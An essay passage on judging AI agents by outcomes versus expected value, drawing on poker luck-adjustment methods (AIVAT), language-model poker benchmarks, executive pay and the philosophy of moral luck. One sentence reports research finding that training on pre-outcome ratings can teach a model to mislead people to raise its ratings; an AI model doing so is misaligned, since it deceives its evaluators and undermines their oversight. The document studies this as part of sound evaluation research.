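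An evaluator who knows only the overall rates would score each choice of A at 0.9 and each switch to B at 0.6. The agent that heeds the warnings would average 0.87 and the agent that ignores them 0.9, so training on those scores would remove the improvement. An evaluator who scored the results would give the agent that heeds the warnings an average of 0.94 and the agent that ignores them 0.9.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues against what it calls human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. According to the paper, this limits performance because "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". It proposes that rewards come from the environment instead. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a tutor's might come from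 exam results. People's reports also qualify if they describe consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good rather than whether the recipe looked promising.

Their examples of success include AlphaProof, which started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more using proof-checking software, and AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go. These are good evidence that a system can learn from results what no human rater could have taught it. They are weaker evidence about noisy decisions, such as those judged by heart rates or exam results, which depend on much besides the assistant's advice. A proof checker always returns the same result for the same proof, and neither chess nor Go involves chance.

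A defender of expected value can reply that the standard is not at fault. Given the warning, B's expected value is 0.6 and A's is 0.2, so a fully informed evaluator would reward the switch. That is correct, but the evaluator in the example is not fully informed. The agent could explain what it had noticed, but the evaluator would have to decide whether to believe it. Relying on the agent's explanation is risky, since Liang and colleagues found that training on ratings given before the outcome is known can teach a model to raise its ratings by misleading people.

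Economists have studied the same problem in human experts. *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who wants to appear able, and distinguishes an employer who sees the expert's action from one who sees its consequences. When the employer can see the action, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what people would expect an able expert to do. The decision is then less likely to be right, and the employer finds it harder to tell able experts from poor ones. An AI trained on its evaluator's approval has a similar incentive to make the expected choice.

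However, Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that observing consequences can leave the employer worse off when some mistakes do much more harm than others. As in the 51% gamble, an expert who wants a reputation for being right may choose the action most likely to prove correct, even if being wrong would be disastrous. The expert's reputation depends on how often the choices succeed, not on how much the employer gains or loses from them.

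### The incentive to find things out

Realized value also gives a system a reason to gather information. Suppose the agent can make a test call before each export to see whether A is working. If A is working, which happens 90% of the time, the agent uses it and the export succeeds. If not, the agent uses B, which works 60% of the time. The agent completes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% of exports, compared with 90% if it skips the call.

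The call is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.06 per export. At a cost of 0.02, the agent averages 0.94 with the call and 0.9 without it, so an agent scored on results will learn to make the call. At 0.08, the average with the call drops to 0.88, and the agent will learn to skip it. The evaluator doesn't have to know these figures, provided that the score includes the cost of the call.

Some ways of judging by the information available give an agent no incentive to investigate. An evaluator who asks only whether the agent made the best choice given what it knew will give full marks to an agent that skipped the call and picked A. An agent that never opened the log could get full marks for picking at random, because it had no reason to prefer either tool. An evaluator who also marks the agent down for skipping the call avoids this problem, but has to think of the call and estimate its value,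 which may be hard when the system has hundreds of ways to investigate.

The score has to cover a long enough period for the information to improve results. An agent that spends an hour testing both tools may finish today's export late and do better on the next thousand. If the evaluator scores each export separately, the hour looks wasted. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience because a step that does harm in the short term can still contribute to later success. They also argue that a system trained only to match experts inherits their mistakes. For instance, a system trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and it would have needed experiments to get further.

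### When the result is the goal

There is also a more philosophical reason to score results. If the facts determine an action's value, the result is what matters, and people need expected value only as a substitute until they know the result.

The fact-based view of value doesn't settle how to score a system, because scoring is itself an action with consequences. Developers score a system's decision to influence its later decisions, because the result of the current one is already fixed. If the system would learn faster from scores based on good estimates of expected value, someone who cares only about results should prefer those scores. The fact-based view does explain why developers should check those estimates against what happened.

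### When unlucky penalties average out

The obvious objection to scoring results is that it punishes sound choices, such as picking A just before a rare failure. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) offers a way to trace such penalties by dividing the total reward from an attempt into three parts: the average the system would normally get, the effect of its own actions (skill) and the effect of chance (luck). For an agent that picks each tool half the time, the average is 0.75 and choosing A adds 0.15. Luck then adds 0.1 if A works, or subtracts 0.9 if A fails, which brings the score to 0.

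A works 90% of the time, so the luck part averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0. The penalties cancel only if the agent faces the same kind of choice many times and each score has only a small effect on what it does next.

Good and bad luck cancel out much more slowly when the same event affects many runs. If an outage takes A down for a day and the agent attempts 500 exports that day, all 500 get a penalty. These penalties look like overwhelming evidence against A, although they contain little more information about A's reliability than a single failure would. Developers can reduce the problem by spreading the runs over many days.

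Penalties may never cancel out if the system stops trying the penalized action, because the good results that would have offset them never arrive. Suppose an agent tries each tool once and afterwards uses whichever has the better average so far. In 6% of cases, A fails on its first try and B works. A's average is then 0 and B's can never fall to 0, so the agent uses B forever. Nakayashiki's models had a milder version of this problem when they wrote themselves a lesson after one unlucky run and then switched to the worse tool. An organization that dismisses people after one bad result has the same problem.

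One or a few results are also a poor basis for comparing systems, as they were for comparing Jill's drugs. The number of cases needed depends on how much the results vary, and it can be very large when the main danger is a rare disaster. Suppose a shortcut saves 0.01 on each export but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying records worth 1,000. Its expected value is 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, so the agent should avoid it. In a training run of 1,000 exports, however, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster occurs and the shortcut earns a small bonus every time. An evaluator who knows about the danger could mark the shortcut down the first time the agent proposes it.

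## The case for scoring results after removing luck

An evaluator who knows the odds of the shortcut's rare disaster can also correct each result for luck. An export that uses the shortcut without trouble yields 0.01. The shortcut's expected value is −0.09, so that result includes 0.1 of good luck. Subtracting the luck gives the export a score of −0.09, which counts against the shortcut even though nothing went wrong.

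The general formula is:

luck-adjusted score = realized value − luck

The luck term has to average zero over all the ways things could have gone. Suppose 10,000 runs with the shortcut include one disaster. The 9,999 uneventful runs each contain 0.1 of good luck and the disaster contains 999.9 of bad luck, so the total is zero. Subtracting the luck term therefore leaves the average score unchanged, and the adjusted score is still an unbiased estimate of expected value.

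It also scatters less, because luck and results tend to rise and fall together:

Var(result − luck) = Var(result) + Var(luck) − 2 × Cov(result, luck)

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely two quantities move together. The adjustment reduces the variance whenever twice the covariance is larger than the variance of the luck term. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the standard result that a correction of the best possible size leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the original variance, where r is the correlation between the correction and the result. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about a tenth of the variance. An evaluator would then need about a tenth as many cases for the same precision, because the number needed is proportional to the variance.

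### A hand of poker

Suppose an agent and its opponent have each bet 100 chips on a hand of poker. One card is still to come, there is no more betting, and the agent has an 80% chance of winning. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = +60 chips.

| Result | Chips gained | Luck | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wins | +100 | +40 | +60 |
| Agent loses | −100 | −160 | +60 |

The luck averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−160) = 0. An evaluator who counted chips over 100 such hands would typically be off by about 8 chips per hand, while one who adjusted for luck would get +60 from a single hand.

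But the agent may have been lucky to get into such a strong position. If it held excellent cards, a +60 reflects the deal more than how it played. To judge the play, the evaluator also has to correct for every card dealt earlier in the hand.

### How AIVAT works

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, published a method for doing this, whose name stands for "action-informed value assessment tool". The evaluator needs the odds of each card, the exact strategy of at least one player, and a value function, which is a program that estimates how many chips a position is worth. The method has five steps:

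1. Choose the value function before looking at the hands.
2. Wherever a card came, estimate the value of the position after each card that could have come, and average these estimates using the known odds. Subtract the estimate for the card that did come. The difference is the correction for that card.
3. Do the same for each choice by the player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good poker players randomize, so a strategy might call for a bluff one time in three, and whether the player bluffed on this occasion is partly luck.
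4. Replace the chips won in the hand with an average over all the private cards this player could have held, weighted by how likely each is given how the player acted. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were.
5. Add up the average from step 4 and all the corrections.

In the hand above, the average before the last card is +60 and the value after a losing card is −100. The correction is 60 − (−100) = +160, which turns the loss of 100 into +60.

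The value function can be wrong without biasing the score. Suppose it values the agent's position at +80 after a winning card and −40 after a losing one. The average before the card is then 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−40) = +56. The adjusted score is 100 + (56 − 80) = +76 for a win and −100 + (56 + 40) = −4 for a loss. These scores still average 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × (−4) = +60, and they are 80 chips apart instead of 200.

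This works for any value function that the evaluator fixes in advance. The cards are dealt with the probabilities used in step 2, so over many hands the estimates after a card average out to the estimate before it. Each correction therefore averages zero, and so does their sum. Burch and colleagues add that players can't make themselves look better by adapting their play to an unbiased measure.

In a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the scores by 68%, compared with 18% for an older method that corrected only for the cards. Cutting the standard deviation to about a third means a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. This matters because people play slowly. Four professionals took seven days to play 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico. They won by a margin that players consider huge, but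 the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Step 3 makes AIVAT better suited to scoring players than to scoring single decisions. If the evaluator knows the strategy of the player being scored, the correction removes the effect of the player's chance choice of action. For example, if an export agent picks each tool half the time, correcting for its own pick would move every score to 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6, and training could no longer favor A. An evaluator who wants to give feedback on the pick has to omit that correction.

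### Poker scores for language models

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to score language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays far better than people. The known strategy here is the opponent's, so the corrections leave the models' own decisions in the score. The results below are in big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). The ± figures are one standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

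| Player | Raw result | Luck-adjusted result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 ± 2.3 |
| Always folding | −63.1 | −64.6 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 ± 13.1 |

On the raw results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat GTO Wizard AI, an opponent that no person can match. GPT-5.4's margin of +29.1 was almost six times the usual winning margin of a strong professional. In the benchmark's detailed scores, averaging over the private cards that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces that margin to +5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for good cards and 13.8 for the opponent's random choices, which happened to favor GPT-5.4, leaves −17.8.

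A swing of that size is not very surprising. In Burch and colleagues' simulations, raw results varied enough that a 5,000-hand average would typically be off by about 18 big blinds per 100 hands. The players in this benchmark also had twice as many chips to lose. Playing more hands would have been expensive, since GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915.

Provost and colleagues take their claim that AIVAT needs ten times fewer hands from the original paper by Burch and colleagues. The saving on this benchmark may be larger. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) examined 71,439 hands played by 15 combinations of language model and prompting method, and found that the adjustment cut the variance by a median factor of 54. Better value estimates could explain the difference, since Burch and colleagues used a crude value function that didn't distinguish between most card situations.

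*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether expert advice helps. Its program reads the position, selects the relevant parts of a rulebook written by experienced players, and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. Both improvements are a little over twice their standard error. Claude Opus 4.7's losses fell from 17.0 to 8.7, but the standard error of that difference is about 7, so it could easily be chance. Even after the adjustment for luck, 5,000 hands are enough to detect a large improvement but too few to measure it precisely.

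GTO Wizard runs a platform for learning poker, and this evaluation uses its own product. Its agent is the opponent, its software calculates the luck, and the company gains commercially if the agent looks unbeatable. *PokerSkill* isn't an independent check, because it uses the same opponent and scoring. Errors in the company's value estimates wouldn't bias the results, but errors in the probabilities it records for its agent's choices could. The agent is proprietary, so outsiders can't readily inspect the estimates or the probabilities.

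The adjusted score also measures play against only this one opponent. Provost and colleagues explain that GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to other players, so it never exploits a predictable one. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every game to one who noticed the pattern. The luck-adjusted score against the random opponent would still be zero.

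### Bad value estimates

Kim and Sandholm show that evaluators can bias the adjusted score by choosing the value function after seeing the hands. Suppose the agent in the 100-chip example has just lost. An evaluator who wants it to look good keeps the value after a losing card at −100 but claims that a winning card would have been worth +1,000. The average before the card becomes 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × (−100) = +780, the correction is +880, and the loss adjusts to +780. If the evaluator had fixed these values in advance, a win would have adjusted to −120 and the average would still have been +60, but choosing them only after a loss removes that balance.

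They demonstrated this on 10,000 real hands that the poker program Pluribus played against professionals. When they tuned the value function to minimize the spread of the scores, all 14 players appeared to win by more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands. That is impossible, since one player's gain at poker is another's loss. By tuning it differently, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost, either way with overwhelming statistical significance.

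Their remedy is to freeze the value function before the evaluation. Li, Chen and Huang prove that a slightly looser rule is enough. The value function can keep learning during a match, as long as the estimates for each hand use only data from earlier hands.

Even an honest value function can make results noisier if it is inaccurate. Kim and Sandholm trained one on a small sample of the Pluribus hands. Counting chips gave Pluribus's win rate a standard error of 8.8 big blinds per 100 hands, and using the value function raised it to 9.9. They then gave less weight to hands where the function's estimates were less certain, which lowered the error to 7.5. They describe this as a 43% reduction in the hands needed, but that is relative to their own unweighted version. Compared with counting chips, the reduction is about 27%, and weighting hands in this way can introduce some bias.

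They could correct only for the cards, because Pluribus's strategy isn't public. The researchers who built Pluribus had the strategy and used AIVAT in full. Pluribus had lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands in chips, but their adjusted result was a win of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Much of AIVAT's benefit therefore seems to depend on knowing exactly how likely a player was to take each action, which an evaluator of human decisions almost never knows.

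### Baselines that use hindsight

The baselines that developers subtract in reinforcement learning are a simple form of luck adjustment. They remove the luck of getting an easy or hard task, but not the luck of what happens after the agent acts.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extends baselines by letting them depend on events after the decision. Suppose the company's network sometimes goes down, and both export tools fail when it does. An evaluator who later learns of an outage can compare each run with the average score for runs during outages, which is 0. A failure during an outage then adds nothing to the case against either tool, so 500 failures during the same outage no longer look like evidence against tool A.

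The agent may have caused the event that looks like luck. If tool B sometimes overloads the network, treating every outage as bad luck excuses failures that came from choosing B. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train the baseline to use information about later events only when that information doesn't reveal what the agent did.

Another way to remove luck is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and every chance event had gone the same way. Noise that affects both versions equally cancels out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tested a method based on this idea in an artificial task with 100 successive choices. The first choice led either to a branch where the last action decided the reward, or to one where later actions had no effect and the expected reward was half as large. Several ordinary methods did as well as the new one or better without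 added noise, but under heavy noise they all got worse and the new method outperformed them. Comparing two versions of the same run usually requires a simulator or a good model of the environment, which many real tasks don't have.

### Executives paid for luck

Economists have made a similar argument about pay. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) states it as the informativeness principle, under which a contract should use anything that is informative about the agent's choice of action and leave out anything that isn't. Informative events can include ones the agent can't influence. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* gives the example of a manager whose firm's share price rises. Other firms' share prices help show how much of the rise was due to the economy, so it is better to tie her pay to how her firm did relative to similar ones.

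Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, set out the simplest version as a formula:

performance = executive's contribution + observable luck + unobservable luck

For an oil company, the price of crude oil is observable luck. Under the basic theory, shareholders should subtract its effect before deciding on executives' pay. Executives can't change the oil price, so tying their pay to it gives them no useful incentive. It also makes their pay riskier, so the company has to offer more to attract anyone. An AI model in training doesn't need to be compensated for risk, but when its scores are noisy, developers need more runs to get the same information. Unobservable luck still affects an executive's pay, as it would an AI's score.

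Bertrand and Mullainathan found that companies generally didn't subtract luck when setting chief executives' pay. At the largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994, pay rose by about 0.38% for each 1% rise in shareholder wealth, and by 0.35% when a change in the oil price had caused the rise in wealth. They got similar results for exchange rates and industry-wide swings across a broader group of companies. An additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33%, which suggests that boards could have filtered out more luck if someone had pressed them to.

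There may be good reasons not to filter out all luck. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that luck can make it easier for a company to keep its promises about pay, though that has little to do with judging decisions. *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2000), an earlier version of the same research, raises the more relevant objection that rewarding an executive for foreseeing an oil shock encourages executives to watch for the next one.

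An evaluator can remove luck from a company's result by subtracting the effect that the same shock had on similar companies. Suppose a fall in the oil price costs most oil companies 10% of their value, but one whose chief executive had prepared for it loses 4%. Subtracting the industry's loss gives that executive a score of +6%. Ignoring everything the company lost because of the oil price would instead give a score of 0, with no credit for preparing.

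### When nobody knows the odds

The odds in a shuffled deck are known, but outside games the evaluator usually has to estimate how likely each result was. An error in that estimate does more harm than a poor value function. If the evaluator of the 100-chip hand thinks the agent had a 70% chance of winning, they will adjust every win and every loss to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40. The true figure is +60, and playing more hands won't bring the average closer to it.

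The outdated manual causes the same problem for exports. If the evaluator believes that tool A works half the time, they subtract 0.5 from each success for good luck and add 0.5 to each failure for bad luck, so every run with A scores 0.5. The score then depends only on the evaluator's estimate, which is the same weakness that scoring by expected value has. An evaluator who didn't know what the warning messages meant would also count the extra successes of an agent that heeds them as good luck.

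The evaluator can catch such mistakes because correct luck terms average zero over many runs. With the outdated manual, they would average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.4 over many runs with A. If an agent seems to be that lucky for hundreds of runs, that is a clear sign that the manual is wrong. This check needs a long record, which a new plan doesn't have. For some public events, market prices can supply odds that don't depend on the evaluator's judgment.

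A more cautious evaluator can correct only for chance events whose odds are known. When an opponent's strategy is secret, AIVAT makes no correction for that player's choices, so the score stays unbiased but varies more. Developers can use the same approach in testing, where they often create some of the chance themselves. If a test program switches tool A off at random in 10% of runs, they know those odds exactly and can subtract that luck without estimating how often A fails for other reasons.

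Even an evaluator who can calculate the odds perfectly has to decide which information to base them on. If the odds are based only on the log, a failure with A gets an adjusted score of 0.9. But a test call would have shown that A was down. An evaluator who thinks the agent should have made that call can say that A had no chance of working, so the failure involved no bad luck and the same run scores 0.

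## Whether luck should count in praise and blame

Two export agents both skip a test call they should have made. Tool A works for the first agent but is down for the second, which loses its records. The agents were equally careless, and their results differed only because of the state of a tool that neither controlled. Philosophers have debated the human version of this case since the 1970s, when Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), he expected the phrase to sound like a contradiction, because many people think luck can't make anyone morally better or worse.

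### Two careless drivers

Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the bad brakes contribute to the child's death, the driver will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for neglecting the brakes. He is equally negligent either way, and he has no control over whether a child runs out.

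Now imagine two such drivers, only one of whom meets a child. Three claims about them seem true:

1. The drivers differ only in something that neither of them controlled.
2. Two people deserve the same moral assessment if they differ only in things beyond their control.
3. The driver who killed a child deserves more blame.

The three claims can't all be true. Claim 1 is part of the example, so either claim 2 or claim 3 must be false. Claim 2 follows from the control principle, the principle that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. This principle explains why you would stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes once you learned that someone had pushed her.

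Claim 3 fits both how people ordinarily blame each other and much of the law. In *Don't Be Cruel*, Sarch (2022) imagines Jack and Jill each driving at 55 mph in a 25 mph zone, aware of the danger. Jill kills a child who darts out, and Jack hits nobody. Many jurisdictions have no general crime of reckless endangerment that Jack could be charged with.

Nagel doesn't think we can simply treat the drivers as a counterexample to the control principle, because new cases keep supporting it. When people discover another way in which someone lacked control, they usually come to feel that this matters too. He compares the problem to skepticism about knowledge, which also comes from applying ordinary standards consistently, and he offers no solution.

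Nagel disagrees with judging a decision only by the information available. In 1825 the Decembrists persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar. They would be heroes if they had won, but they lost and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their troops suffered. Nagel accepts that we can assess their choice by what they could have known, but he thinks another assessment has to wait for the result, because the result determines what they did. He denies that this is just a change of mood after the fact. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still on the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not.

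For negligence and failed attempts, Nagel suggests that ordinary blame follows a rough formula:

blame = fault × seriousness of the result

A driver who was in no way careless is not to blame, however terrible the result. The same would be true of an agent that read the log, made every sensible check, picked tool A and failed. In these cases, bad luck can increase blame only if there was some carelessness to begin with. Nagel admits that this rule fits decisions like the Decembrists' less well, because there the result can turn praise into blame.

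Williams discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander won't feel. He will think it would have been much better if he had done otherwise, and he may also want to make amends. Other people will feel sorry for him and tell him it wasn't his fault, but they also recognize that he has a special relation to the death. Nagel points out that this isn't yet moral luck, since the driver has nothing to reproach himself for.

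Nagel also lists luck in a person's character, in the situations they face and in the earlier causes of their actions, but the dispute over feedback is mainly about luck in results.

### Responsible for more, or more responsible

Michael Zimmerman, who also defends the Prospective View of obligation, rejects claim 3. He distinguishes what someone is responsible for (scope) from how responsible they are (degree). The driver who kills a child is responsible for the death as well as the bad brakes, while the other driver is responsible only for the brakes. Zimmerman thinks they are equally blameworthy despite this difference in scope. An incident report on the two export agents could likewise list the lost records for only one agent and give both the same grade for carelessness.

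This accounts for much of what people want to say about the drivers, but the reasoning is hard to confine to results. Suppose George shoots Henry for insulting him, while Georg doesn't shoot Henrik only because he is deaf and never hears Henrik's insults. If Georg would otherwise have freely killed Henrik, Zimmerman holds that Georg is as responsible as George, even though there is nothing Georg is responsible for. By this standard, nearly everyone deserves blame and praise because of countless things they would have done in other circumstances.

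Some critics doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would freely have done. Others find it unfair to judge people on such facts. The philosopher Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful, isolated society and never developed the traits needed to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated under conditions like those in Nazi Germany, but Hanna thinks she is less culpable than someone who actually collaborated.

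A defender of equal blame could avoid these conclusions by applying the control principle only to results. That would support blaming the two drivers equally, but the defender would need a reason to exclude luck after the decision and allow it before. Nagel cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's remark that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision as easily as something can deflect a bullet.

### The result as evidence of carelessness

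Another way to reject claim 3 is to explain why it seems true. A bad result is evidence of carelessness, as in Baron and Hershey's case of the nurse and the bed rail. If we really knew that both drivers had been equally careless, we would stop treating them differently.

Experiments give some support to the view that luck should not count in blame. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, found that people who compared a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side mostly blamed them equally. In related studies, people who saw only one of the two blamed the unlucky agent more, almost entirely because they thought that agent had been more negligent.

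If this is right, an evaluator who can see that both agents skipped the same call has no reason to blame the unlucky export agent more. People might still want to punish it more, though. In the dice games described below, everyone could see exactly what each player had chosen, and the results still affected how much people punished.

### Accepting moral luck

Some philosophers keep claim 3 and give up the control principle for results. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck often affects how much praise or blame people deserve. Someone who takes this view can still excuse the woman who was pushed. Control could determine whether a person deserves any blame, and the result could help determine how much, as in Nagel's formula.

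If results count in blame, a bird flying into the path of a bullet can make the person who fired it less blameworthy. Nagel compares holding people responsible for results to strict liability, the legal rule that makes people answer for harm even when they weren't at fault. He thinks it may have its uses in law but seems irrational as a moral position. Adam Smith had noticed the same conflict two centuries earlier. He thought everyone accepts in the abstract that only intentions deserve praise or blame, but hardly anyone sticks to this in particular cases.

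### Taking responsibility beyond one's fault

Susan Wolf thinks observers should judge the two drivers equally, but that the driver who killed a child should respond differently. He should take responsibility for the death, for instance by apologizing and offering to help the family, even though he was no more at fault than the other driver. Wolf calls this willingness to take responsibility a "nameless virtue" and likens it to generosity, because it involves giving more than justice requires. People may mistake their sense that he ought to respond this way for a judgment that he is more to blame.

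Wolf's account explains what would be wrong with an unlucky driver who pointed out that the other driver's brakes were just as bad and walked away. One objection is that if the unlucky driver is right to blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Another is that people want him to blame himself more and also judge that he is more to blame, and Wolf leaves out that judgment.

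Wolf's virtue could guide what an AI agent does after a failure. An agent that has lost a customer's records should report the loss and try to recover them, whether or not it was careless. Developers can reward that response as a separate decision without lowering the score for the earlier choice.

### Punishing results without blaming more

The law can treat lucky and unlucky people differently even if they are equally blameworthy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the practical reason that a state can't lock up every drunk driver, but it can threaten each of them with prison if they turn out to be unlucky. Suppose one drunk trip in 1,000 kills someone, and the courts jail only those drivers, for ten years each. The average penalty is then the same as if the courts jailed every drunk driver for 3.65 days for each trip.

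This is the same argument as the one for scoring results, but with penalties instead of rewards. The penalties are right on average, but each one falls on a driver who was no worse than those who got home safely. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why criminals who fail to cause the harm they intended should be punished less than those who succeed, if they are equally wicked and dangerous. The Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some cases.

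The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks that punishing accidents may also have a purpose that people aren't aware of. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he based a survey on a real case from 2014, in which a teenage driver unknowingly ran over two children hiding in a pile of leaves. 94% of respondents wanted a prison sentence when the children died, while 85% wanted no punishment when nobody was in the leaves.

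### The trembling-hand games

People who answer surveys may suspect that the unlucky driver was more careless, so *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) used an experiment in which the choice was visible. Player 1 chose one of three dice and rolled it to divide $10 with Player 2. The first die gave Player 1 everything on a roll of 1 to 4, split the money equally on a 5 and gave Player 2 everything on a 6. The second die usually produced an equal split, and the third usually gave everything to Player 2. Any die could produce any of the three results, so the choice of die showed what Player 1 was trying to do and the roll added luck.

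Player 2 could add up to $9 to Player 1's payoff or subtract up to $9 from it, at no cost to Player 2, and decided in advance how to respond to each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out these responses in only one game in ten, so that Player 1 would have little reason to choose a fair die out of fear of losing money. They also ran a version in which Player 1 had to roll a die with equal chances of each result, and another in which Player 1 set the split directly. Thirty pairs took part in each version.

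Of the 30 people who responded to the dice, 11 considered only the result, 14 considered both the result and the choice, and 5 always gave the same reward. Nobody considered only the choice. Comparing the versions let Cushman and colleagues separate three reasons for treating a selfish player worse than a fair one:

| Reason | Average reduction in payoff |
|---|---|
| Player 1 chose the selfish die | $1.47 |
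| The split was selfish, even when Player 1 had no control over it | $2.17 |
| The split was selfish and Player 1 had partial control over it | a further $2.12 |

The second row probably reflects a wish to even out the money. The third row is the most relevant to moral luck, because Player 2 punished a bad result more when Player 1 had some influence over it, even if Player 1 had picked a fair die. Player 1's influence had no matching effect on rewards for good results. Player 2 gave about $2.50 more after a generous split than after an equal one, whether or not Player 1 had any control, and choosing the generous die earned no detectable extra reward.

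*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) tested whether outcomes matter as much when people choose a partner as when they reward or punish one. One player rolled one of two dice to split $4 with another. The selfish die gave the roller everything two times in three and otherwise split the money equally, and the fair die had the opposite odds. One group of 31 people could then add or subtract up to $2 from the roller's payoff. Another 31 decided whether to keep the same partner for a second round.

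Of the people who could punish, 14 took the choice of die into account and 14 took the result into account. Of those who could switch partners, 24 responded to the choice and 8 to the result. Among people who responded to either, the difference over results was clear, with 74% of those who could punish responding to the result, compared with 29% of those who could switch partners. When the comparison included the many people who treated every case alike, the difference wasn't statistically significant until Martin and Cushman added hypothetical answers from the rollers.

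### Why punishing an accident might teach

Martin and Cushman explain the difference by the purpose of each response. Someone choosing a partner wants to predict how that person will behave, and intentions predict that better than a lucky or unlucky roll does. Someone who punishes wants to change how the other person behaves. A person who does harm without meaning to, or even noticing, has no bad intention to punish, but punishing the harm gives them a reason to be more careful. A child who breaks a plate while setting the table meant no harm, but a mild scolding may still teach the child to hold the next plate more firmly.

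The explanation predicts that people will punish accidents less when the person had no control, because there is nothing to teach. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, reports results that fit this prediction. In a separate study, Martin and Cushman (2016) found that people punished an accident more when the agent had freely chosen to do the right thing than when someone had forced the agent to do it, even though they rated the free agent's character more highly.

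None of these experiments measured learning. Cushman planned to use games of dice and darts to test whether people learn better from punishment based on their results or on their intentions, according to a summary of his research grant on Grantome. The project's final report describes how people punish and choose partners, but gives no result on which kind of punishment people learn from better. Martin and Cushman say their findings aren't decisive on this question.

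Their game is also a poor setting for teaching through punishment, because a player who picks the fair die has already made the best choice available. Punishing that player for an unlucky roll can only teach them to choose worse. Martin and Cushman accept this and suggest that people have a general habit of punishing bad results, which usually helps but doesn't in this game. People who punish out of habit may also be harder to exploit than people who reason carefully, because a stubborn partner can't escape punishment by refusing to learn.

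The evolutionary part of the explanation also has critics. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* describes an argument by Nicolas Baumard that costly punishment was very rare in the kinds of societies in which humans evolved, and that people can sustain cooperation just by choosing good partners. If so, humans may have had little evolutionary pressure to develop a special habit of teaching through punishment.

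Even if punishing accidents did evolve as a way to teach, that wouldn't make it fair. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that people and policymakers should notice the habit and ask "whether it might be fairer to focus on intent".

The argument has a more important gap when it is applied to judging decisions. It shows why punishing someone who had no bad intentions can be useful, but a well-intentioned decision can still have poor expected value. A child who carries six plates in one hand means well but is taking a bad risk. An evaluator who sees this and scores expected value can object before anything breaks.

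### Whether feedback to an AI is blame

Nagel and Cushman wrote about people, but their accounts suggest different ways to think about a low score for an AI agent. Nagel says that blaming someone means judging the person, not just saying that something bad happened, and that only certain kinds of things can be judged this way. If feedback to an AI system is blame, the unlucky export agent has a complaint under the control principle, because it made the same mistake as the lucky one. It has no such complaint if feedback is only a way to change the system's behavior, and developers then only need to ask which scores work best.

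The teaching view fits reinforcement learning well, because nobody has to believe that a model deserves its low score. The view still requires some control, though less than the control principle does. The agent's choices have to affect the odds of a result, but they don't have to determine it. If an outage stops both tools, an agent penalized for it learns nothing about which one to pick.

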